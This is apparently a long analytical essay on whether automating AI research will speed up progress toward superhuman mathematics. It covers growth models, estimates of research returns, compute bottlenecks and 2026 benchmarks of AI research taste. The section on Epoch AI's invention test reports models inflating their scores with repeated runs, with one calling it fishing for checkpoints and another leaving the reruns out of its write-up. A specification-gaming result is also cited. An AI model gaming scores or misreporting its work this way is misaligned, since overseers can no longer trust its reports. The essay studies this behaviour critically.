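These limits matter for Hilton's forecast of vastly superhuman mathematics between 2029 and 2033. If growth continued unchanged from 2025, there would be four baseline-years of progress by 2029 and eight by 2033. But if, without the research loop, hardware only doubled each year after 2029 and software improved by 50% a year, effective computing power would grow threefold a year, or about half a baseline-year. The total by 2033 would then be about six baseline-years, with the four years after 2029 adding about half as much progress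 as the four years before.

### With the research loop on

Once AI can do research, R no longer depends on how many people a company can hire. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day, and models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. From these figures, Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

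The workforce also grows as software improves. After full automation of AI research, doubling the efficiency of running a model lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then proportional to A. Leaving experiments aside for now, R can be replaced by a constant times A, and the growth equation becomes

Ȧ = c A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now cA^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, because each doubling of effort improves efficiency by more than the next doubling requires.

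Chan and colleagues consider a case where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 4.5 months and nine take more than three years. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and nine take over six years.

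The example assumes an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Tadepalli's model, which allows for duplicated work, caps λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still fast, so the conclusion depends much more on whether r is above 1 than on λ.

### Estimates of r

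Researchers estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed efficiency gains in several kinds of AI. The computing power needed to train language models to a fixed level had halved about every eight months, and the cost of running them had halved about every 3.6 months. The first figure left out improvements made after the initial training, and the second included cheaper hardware, so they settled on about six months for both. They compared the efficiency gains with the growth in researchers and concluded that r was probably above 1. Tadepalli lists their range as 1 to 4.

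Later estimates of r are mostly lower. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but two of the three intervals extended below 1. An earlier study of computer chess found 0.83. Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, since both efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled each year. Tadepalli estimates 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

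It is hard to draw a firm conclusion from values so close to the threshold. An r of 0.95 implies that progress fades and an r of 1.07 implies that it accelerates, but the two would look almost the same in such data. The measurements also have known biases. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, so some gains credited to research may have required larger training runs, which would make r look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which would make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

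### How large and how fast

Davidson and Houlden used the model to project software progress after full automation, with the supply of chips held constant. They assumed each human researcher would be replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress would then immediately run 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assumed that efficiency could improve by a factor of a million to ten million billion before reaching a limit, and made r decline as software approached that limit.

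In about 60% of their simulations, AI made more than three baseline-years of progress in less than a year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. Because only software was improving, three baseline-years of progress required six years' worth of software progress at the old rate. The authors thought a thirtyfold acceleration over a whole year would require a major change in how AI works. They don't have much confidence in the exact figures, and they call the distance to the limit a massive uncertainty.

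Much of the gain comes from the initial speed-up, which doesn't depend on r being above 1. Even if progress slowed afterwards, the first few months could bring more than a normal year's progress. Someone who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion could still expect the research loop to bring mathematical results forward by years.

### Experiments need computing power

More researchers may not help much if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. AI researchers also need chips to run on. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that AI used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

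A common formula for combining labour L and experimental computing power E is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. If L and E both start at 1 and ρ is −0.2, unlimited labour reduces the first term to zero and R rises to (½)^(−5), or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the objection that, under this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

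That ceiling would stop an explosion but still allow a very large acceleration. It also depends on treating today's laboratories as the natural starting point. A laboratory with the same chips but a single slow researcher could apply the formula to itself and conclude that more labour would never make it more than about thirty times faster. It seems unlikely that today's laboratories, with thousands of people, are at most about thirty times faster than that one-researcher laboratory. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, extra labour always helps, but by less and less, so their model has no fixed ceiling.

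The evidence does not settle which formula is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of its model, labour can largely substitute for computing power. In the other, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, labour and computing power are strong complements. Chan and colleagues read the second result as ruling out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

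Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. But better algorithms also make the largest training runs more efficient. If an experiment has to stay at a fixed fraction of the size of those runs, the laboratory can't run more experiments than before. The reply is stronger if small experiments can predict what will happen at full scale. Researchers already make some such predictions, and AI might make them more reliable.

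### Steps that AI cannot do

Until research is fully automated, the work people still do may limit its overall speed. Suppose AI does half the work of a research project instantly, people do the other half, and neither half can replace the other. The project then goes at most twice as fast. Automating 90% of the work raises the limit to ten times the original speed.

The limit is higher if laboratories can partly make up for a shortage of human work with more of what AI does well. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli considers most likely, automating half the tasks allows up to six times as much research, and automating 90% allows over 300 times as much. Actual gains would be smaller, because reaching these limits would take unlimited AI labour.

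The automated share also keeps growing. Tadepalli estimates its growth from the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that AI completes half the time. On his assumptions about how research work divides into short and long tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. That is more than three times the pace needed to keep human work from stopping the acceleration. The efficiency condition, with an r of 1.07, is less securely met. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

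This reply depends heavily on how well the time horizon represents AI research. Wiblin points out that the time horizon covers fairly clearly specified work in software, security and machine learning, where feedback is good. He thinks important and messy parts of AI research could lag behind by many years. If so, Tadepalli's data would overstate how quickly the human share shrinks. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it tests only one of the two bottlenecks.

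The research loop can speed up progress without being self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, or 60% of the threshold, and they think it is rising. At 60%, an improvement of one unit leads to a further 0.6 units, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. If the ratio stayed constant, the loop could eventually make software progress two and a half times as fast.

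### The time each cycle takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new AI system can only help with research once it exists. Ord argues that this makes runaway growth much harder to reach. He focuses on the generation time, which is how long one trip around the research loop takes. For capabilities to become infinite in a finite time, the cycles must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time, and the improvements must not level off. A fixed minimum generation time rules this out, however large the gain in each cycle.

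Suppose each cycle doubles efficiency and the first takes a year. If every cycle took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would be complete within two years. But if no cycle can take less than a month, the first four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Growth then accelerates for almost two years and settles at one doubling a month, twelve times the original rate. Ord considers this sort of path plausible, with progress accelerating from human speed to machine speed, continuing steadily for a while, and eventually levelling off.

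Training runs can now take three months or more, so the minimum matters in practice. Eth and Davidson suggest that laboratories could use efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of training larger models. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which some of the software progress goes towards shortening runs, and their main conclusion still held. Laboratories can also keep improving an existing model without training a new one. Ord agrees that some cycles can be very short, such as an AI redesigning the software around a fixed model, but expects those gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

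Ord's argument is strongest against the claim that capabilities could become infinite, which hardly anyone expects to happen literally. It is much weaker against Davidson and Houlden's projections, which already include a limit on software. Ord himself notes that a tenfold speedup alone would fit a decade of human-led research into a year.

### What the research loop adds to mathematics

Mathematics is well placed to benefit from better software because proof checkers such as Lean can check its answers. Ord warns that in fields without such a check, even unlimited effective computing power might not produce much progress. More efficient training produces more skill from the same practice, and running models more efficiently allows more attempts at each problem. AI engineers can also improve the search for proofs and build better problem generators and translators. A laboratory can use many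 of these improvements in the next round of practice, without waiting for a new base model.

The supply of chips, electricity and money depends on factories, power stations and investors, so the research loop does not directly increase it. Better AI can, however, bring in more revenue through the commercial loop. A laboratory can also give mathematics a larger share of its existing chips without any research.

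The loop has less effect on total progress than on software progress, because hardware accounts for half of a baseline-year. If the loop doubles the pace of software progress while hardware grows as before, AI makes 1.5 baseline-years of progress per year, not two. Suppose, for illustration, that vastly superhuman mathematics was six baseline-years away in mid-2025. Without the loop, and with no slowdown, it would arrive in mid-2031. If the loop doubled software progress from mid-2026 onwards, it would arrive in late 2029, about 20 months earlier. A slowdown in chip supply would widen the gap between the two dates, because more of the remaining progress would have to come from software.

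## How far skill at mathematics carries over to AI research

Human researchers and a growing supply of chips might be enough to make AI vastly superhuman at mathematics. But Greenblatt objected, in the discussion under *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, that an AI approaching that level could start a feedback loop in AI research, because it would probably also be superhuman at much of the programming in AI laboratories. He guessed that fully automating research engineering would make AI progress about three times as fast. He also saw a decent chance that the AI's skill would extend well beyond tasks whose results are easy to check. If he is right, the condition "absent AI R&D feedback loops" in Hilton's forecast excludes a likely outcome.

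If engineering took up two-thirds of every project and people still had to do the rest, automating the engineering could speed up projects at most threefold. Greenblatt added that automating all of this engineering would require skill in some areas outside the formal domains, so an AI trained only on proofs might not be able to do it.

His objection makes it less likely that superhuman mathematics will exist for years without speeding up AI research. That would require either that laboratories leave a superhuman programmer idle or that mathematical skill transfer poorly to AI research. The objection doesn't make superhuman mathematics itself less likely, since automated AI research would bring it sooner.

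Hilton expected fairly poor transfer. He thought that mathematical reasoning might already be helping models with other work, but that beyond human level it would depend more and more on finely tuned specialist intuitions. He noted that specialised mathematical ability transfers little in people, and that transfer in machine learning is generally worse. His view fits AlphaProof well, since it only writes Lean proofs, but it fits the later provers less well, because many of them are general models that are connected to Lean and also write software.

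Even among general models, the one that scores highest in mathematics does not always score highest in programming. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks. Astra scored 164 on the matching index for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gap is small, and Astra also led the overall index, so the two skills seem closely related but not identical.

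### Which research work is cheap to check

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt ordered tasks by how easily someone can check them. AI does best on tasks where it can easily check its own work as it goes. It does worse on tasks that the company training it can score but that the AI can't easily check while working, such as a question whose answer key only the company has. It does worst when even the company struggles to judge the result. Greenblatt thought most of the drop in performance came as soon as the AI lost the ability to check its own work.

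The reason is that an AI with a good set of tests can try something, see it fail and correct it, for days if necessary, much as a prover can with Lean's error messages. It can therefore usually recover from a bad early decision. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks that need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's usual tasks, but by early 2026 he estimated that it was about twenty times as long. In his own trials, AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on two large software projects, though the code was low quality.

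How easy a task is to check is separate from how much it depends on new ideas. Copying an existing program and doing research mathematics in Lean are both easy to check, but the mathematics may need many new ideas and the copying needs few. Proving a hard theorem is therefore better evidence that an AI can find new ideas than completing a large software project is.

Much of the work in an AI laboratory fits somewhere in this ordering. Writing fast low-level code is the clearest example of an easy-to-verify task. The engineer already has a slow version of the routine that gives the right answers, so a program can run both versions, compare their outputs and time them.

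AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for searching for programs, works on problems of this kind. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting points for further proposals. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. This was a small contribution to the research loop. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving implies that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

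Well-specified internal tools are also easy to check if someone can write tests for them. Greenblatt expected AI to help a good deal with these tools and with turning a precise description of an experiment into efficient code.

It is less clear how far skill at mathematics carries over to small training experiments. A program can measure the result of a short run, but someone has to decide which run is worth doing and whether the result will hold for a larger model. The easiest cases are changes to a model's prompts or to the software around it, where a good, cheap benchmark already exists. Greenblatt was unsure about building practice environments for models, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is good.

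A full-scale training run produces plenty of measurements, but each run can take months and use a large part of a company's computing power. Some shortcuts that work in small runs behave differently in large ones. An AI would need research taste at least as good as that of the best human experts to use full-scale runs more efficiently than they do, and Greenblatt thought that was probably years away.

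The choice of research direction is the hardest to check, because a laboratory that spends two years on one approach never learns what the same people would have achieved with another.

Greenblatt concluded that little current AI research was straightforwardly easy to verify and needed few ideas. He expected excellent performance on that part alone to bring a moderate speed-up before something else limited the laboratories' progress. This is more cautious than his threefold estimate, which assumed the automation of all research engineering. But if AI could do easy-to-verify tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, he expected laboratories to find a new way to make rapid progress, perhaps through vast numbers of small experiments. He also believed that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, which very fast engineers with unremarkable taste could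 greatly help with.

### Proofs as programs

Another reader of Hilton's post made the stronger claim that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. The argument relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, in which a mathematical statement is a type, which describes what a program takes in and returns, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. For example, a proof that A implies B is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

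Some proofs are also useful programs. For example, a constructive proof that every list of numbers can be put in increasing order must show how to do it, so the proof is a sorting program. Lean is based on this correspondence between proofs and programs, and it checks a proof the same way it checks whether a program has the right type.

The argument holds only to the extent that the statement captures what the programmer wants. If the statement required only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Also requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input rules this out, but the statement still doesn't cover speed. Selection sort and merge sort both satisfy it. To sort a million numbers, selection sort, which repeatedly searches for the smallest remaining number, needs about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which combines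 short sorted lists into longer ones, needs about 20 million.

A specification can limit the number of steps a program takes, but its running time on an AI chip also depends on how it moves data through memory, and running time is easier to measure than to prove. Also, not every proof contains a usable program. A mathematician can prove that something exists by showing that its absence would lead to a contradiction, without giving any way to find it. Lean allows such proofs, and the reader who made the argument seems to have had them in mind, since they put "constructive" in brackets with a question mark in their comment.

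The biggest omission is a question from AI research, whether a training method produces a better language model. An engineer can specify that a program must carry out the method correctly, and a superhuman prover could show that it does. But nobody can write down a mathematical statement whose proof would show that the resulting model is better, because that depends on the text people have written and on what they want from the model. The engineer has to run the program and measure the result. The correspondence therefore gives good reason to expect a superhuman mathematician to write correct code to a precise specification, but little evidence of how well it would do at experiments.

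Mathematics might also help AI research more directly. Another comment under Hilton's post suggested that AI could help build a theory of why deep learning works, letting engineers design networks from principles instead of by trial and error, or find better training algorithms. This could happen, but the theorems would need assumptions that hold for real networks, and researchers would probably have to discover those assumptions by experiment. Hilton noted that formal results are not the main bottleneck in most experimental sciences, and AI research is currently one of the more experimental ones.

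### Is AI research easier than mathematics?

In August 2026, Greenblatt debated these questions with Dwarkesh Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. He argued that AI research suits AI better than mathematics does in some ways. Companies can build thousands of small research tasks, such as training a model the size of GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) on eight chips, and use reinforcement learning to make a larger model better at them. He expected this skill to transfer well, though not amazingly well, to full-scale research.

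Greenblatt's main reason was that AI research gives partial progress signals. A team that wants to halve the time a training run takes can tell when it is halfway there, and improvements usually combine. If seven changes each cut the remaining time by 10%, the run takes less than half as long as before. A mathematician who has proved seven lemmas may have no idea whether the theorem is any closer, and an almost finished proof fails in Lean just as a hopeless one does. Partial progress signals are therefore an advantage for AI research, at least in experiments small enough to repeat.

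Patel doubted that measurable improvements would be enough. He said AI had settled specific conjectures but had not come up with anything like topology or group theory. AI research, he added, sometimes needs new ways of thinking too. His example was scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and computing power. A researcher who discovers them makes later training runs much better, but the benefit takes a long time to show up in any score.

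Greenblatt replied that founding group theory was one of the greatest achievements in mathematics, and that AI was already doing the equivalent of "baby's first new theory" when it found an unexpected construction or connection. He saw a continuum between these results and major theories. He also called machine learning a shallow field, since anyone can explain scaling laws quickly, while the deepest ideas in mathematics take years to understand. Patel wondered whether machine learning would get deeper once researchers had used up the easy ideas, perhaps by 2030. Greenblatt agreed this could be right, but expected most of the later work to consist of more complicated infrastructure and good intuitions about experiments.

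An idea that is quick to explain can still be hard to find, though, and Greenblatt gave an example. He thought researchers could probably have used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-3, released in 2020, to reason step by step, with interesting results in mathematics. The method took several more years to catch on. Patel asked why capable researchers had first needed so much more computing power if AI research responds so well to intelligence. Greenblatt blamed bugs and the difficulty of getting many small settings right, which abundant computing power helps compensate for. This supports his view that the field depends less on deep theory than on practical details. But intuition for such details is a large part of research taste, and Greenblatt said that AI still lacked much of it. He judged the models of the time about as good as mediocre machine learning researchers, whom he did not consider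 very helpful.

When Patel asked which part of AI research was the least verifiable, Greenblatt named decisions about large experiments, where a laboratory gets only a few tries. He thought companies could partly work around this limit. They can do more of their research on smaller models, accepting a weaker final model to get more rounds of experiments. They can also train AI to find bugs by planting subtle ones in a training program and rewarding the model for spotting them. After a real experiment, they can often tell whether the AI's decision was good, and train on that too.

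Patel's last doubt was about judging the new model. An AI that builds its successor has to know whether the successor will be good at running a company or negotiating a treaty, and no one can fit those tasks into a practice environment. This is a serious problem for the claim that automated AI research would quickly produce AI that is better than people at everything. It matters much less for mathematics, because Lean can check the successor's proofs. Automated research could therefore keep improving mathematical ability even if it stopped producing reliable gains in work that is harder to check.

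### Experiments with a clear score

Several groups tested research skill directly in 2026, with very different results. AI did best when it had a fixed problem and a clear score.

*TastyBench* (2025) treats research taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips. It distinguishes choosing a problem from designing experiments and interpreting their results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured only experiment design and interpretation. They gave models eight new AI research tasks, kept secret so that no model can train on them. In an example task they published but did not use, the model must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good web text as well as possible.

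The model being tested described each experiment to a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran it on a single high-end chip and reported the results. Every attempt had 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same conditions, with the same coding AI. The best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

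A model has a compute multiplier of 2 if it reaches in 20 hours a score that an expert needs 40 hours to reach. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

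A multiplier of 2.3 does not mean the results were 2.3 times as good. Suppose an expert makes 95% of the total improvement in the first 20 hours and the last 5% in the next 20. A model that makes the same total improvement in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, even though it was only about 5% ahead of the expert at 20 hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores regardless of the time taken, they found that the models' scores relative to the experts had doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Saving computing power is still valuable because experiments are one of the main limits on the research loop, but the slower trend is a better guide to how far AI can take a problem.

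The clear score also seems to have helped. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn ran a version in which they told the model that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score visible, which puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Still, Greenblatt's ordering would predict a drop when an AI can no longer check its own work.

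Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied when nothing important changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start. Mathematicians using Lean don't need to repeat their checks this way, because a valid proof stays valid however often Lean checks it.

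Other tests with clear scores suggest that most gains come from small adjustments. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an experiment in which two models made training an image-recognition network about 23% faster, mostly by cutting a deliberately padded schedule of 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Both considered using smaller images early in training, the idea behind Fable's record, but neither tried it. Their failure was more in judging which ideas to try than in coming up with them.

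### Inventing a method

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the models' work for new ideas. An AI with access to the research literature classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found that every component already existed in some form. A search of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs found no new components either. Most of the better submissions combined known techniques. The AI company Prime Intellect got a similar result from autonomous research runs without internet access, where the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

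The human experts didn't invent anything in TasteVal either. By the same classification, 20% of their submissions tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known techniques and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip, with a score to improve, may be a poor setting for invention. A researcher can do well on these tasks without new ideas, so the test provides little evidence of whether AI can have them.

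*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch gave each a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of chip time, but no internet access. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-developed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing it.

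Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. After adjusting for the slower training it caused and excluding gains from repeated runs, the figure was 15%. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation, and their own records show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns. In mathematics, Lean would reject a false proof however many times it was resubmitted. In AI research, a score can rise through luck even when it seems to be a reliable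 check, so people have to check the work, which takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Models also had trouble carrying out an idea that worked, even when they already knew it. By the time the test was complete, newer models had appeared whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the method from memory and got the highest score, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments.

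Mathematical invention gives only limited reason to expect better. When an AI tries an unusual construction in a proof, Lean can check whether the argument holds. An unusual training method can fail because the idea is wrong, the code has a bug or one setting is wrong, and an experiment often doesn't show which. Fable 5.1 may have abandoned a working method because of a bug or a wrong setting.

Epoch AI's test has an important weakness, however. It compared models with a single published success, and researchers try many methods that fail for every one good enough to publish. An expert with the same 3,000 hours of chip time might well have fallen short too. TasteVal instead compared models with experts who had the same limited resources. This difference partly explains why models beat the experts on TasteVal but achieved 15% of the gain on Epoch AI's test, even though both tests gave them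 something to measure.

### Questions without a score

Removing the score made the agents' results much worse. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Researchers who had written those papers graded the agents' answers as if they were conference submissions. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the models, and additional chips for experiments.

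The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem without help, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But they lacked judgement about the research. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents rejected their most ambitious ideas based on small tests with little data. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

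Each agent sent its drafts to a second AI acting as a reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. The agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers like these might provide a training signal, but with only two papers, both bad, they could not tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or just rejected everything.

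The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions, so they may have been harder on the agents than an ordinary reviewer would be. Two papers are also a very small sample. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, and the graders' main complaints are not narrow matters of taste.

The task must explain most of the difference from TasteVal, rather than the arrival of newer models such as Opus 5.5. The agents in both main runs were Claude Opus 4.8, which Jaffe and Sherburn also tested. In their tests, it had a multiplier of 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it was roughly level with the best human attempts. The same model nearly matched experts when it had a fixed problem and a score, but failed badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

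The weakness also appears when models only have to compare ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. To make the labels reliable, the researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and only judgements they held with strong confidence were kept. The researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, reached 60% with maximum reasoning effort and 48% with low effort.

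With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so Fable 5's result is at the edge of what luck could produce. Fable 5 also scored highest of several models, which makes it more likely that its score was lucky. The human figure is well above that range.

A test based on preferences is also limited, because the researchers' favourites might not have produced the best research. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors distinguishes research taste that can be measured precisely from research taste that is hard to verify, and warns that training a model on one hard-to-verify test may not help it much on another. The tests also cover different fields, so a model could be good at choosing experiments to improve a language model but poor at judging which safety proposals matter.

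Training may improve AI's poor judgement of research ideas. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at rating research pitches in management, but that training language models on journals' past publication decisions improved their judgement. AI laboratories have large records of their own experiments, including what worked, and could train models on them in the way Greenblatt proposed to Patel. An AI would learn most from these records about the kinds of experiment people have already run often, and least about full-scale runs and new directions, where taste matters most.

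How much these failures would limit the research loop depends on what AI laboratories spend their time on. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier AI development relies on open-ended research, as opposed to improving known measures. If Greenblatt is right that a lot of progress comes from uninteresting work, an AI with the skills to be superhuman at mathematics would speed up AI research considerably but still be unable to write a good paper. The separation Hilton described would then be between superhuman mathematics and full automation of AI research, and the research loop would already be partly running.

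It is less clear whether a partly running loop would sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn added their measured improvement in experimental skill to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI's help had so far reached about 60% of the level needed. In a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would do so only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took up more than about 30% of spending. The calculation assumes that skill on a single chip improves at the same rate as skill in frontier research. Even with that generous assumption, the result depends on removing people from the decisions that the agents in the open-ended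 test handled worst.

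## What AI proved in 2025 and 2026, and with what kind of system

AI was still bad at open-ended research in 2026, but it proved hundreds of new theorems. In July 2025 it was solving secondary-school competition problems. By November 2026 it had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The kind of system that found these proofs also matters. A specialised system such as AlphaProof, built only to prove theorems, could improve for years without being any use to the engineers in an AI laboratory. People also use general-purpose models to write software and run experiments, and training that makes such a model better at proofs may also make it better at engineering.

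### The Olympiad and the unit distance problem

AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad using Lean and taking up to three days per problem. A year later, an OpenAI model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Former medallists gave its answers 35 of 42 points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the model had received very little Olympiad-specific work. The reinforcement learning system used to train it had also produced an agent for general computer tasks and a model that narrowly lost a programming contest to a human.

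Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* adds that OpenAI's core team was three researchers, who spent two months on the final push. Google prepared its Gemini model more specifically for the Olympiad. According to the account quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google trained it on extra theorem-proving data and gave it good solutions to earlier problems and general hints about the Olympiad. Both companies still started from general language models.

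The Olympiad problems had known answers, but in May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a question that had been open for nearly 80 years. The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid gives slightly more, n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

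OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This is small, but it stays fixed as n grows, while the extra term in the grid's exponent shrinks. When n is large enough, the new arrangements therefore have more pairs than the grid by any chosen factor.

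Erdős's grid can be understood through the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems with richer symmetries, and used well-known tools from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. The use of these tools in plane geometry surprised number theorists.

Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI described the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added software for searching through proof strategies. People chose a collection of Erdős's problems and gave them to the model. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many of the other problems the model failed to solve.

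### Ten results for $2,000

At the start of August, OpenAI released ten more results, this time from an early version of its next general model, GPT-6 Astra. The model constructed the first groups known not to be sofic, meaning that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate them. It also disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, about when a group can be recovered from an algebra built from it. In computer science, it proved that finding even an approximately closest point in a lattice is hard, a result related to the security of post-quantum cryptography.

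OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. This excludes the later work of preparing the manuscripts, which people did using the model, and of writing a Lean proof of each result, which the model did. OpenAI again did not say how many problems it had tried without success, so the average cost per solution could be much higher if failed attempts were included.

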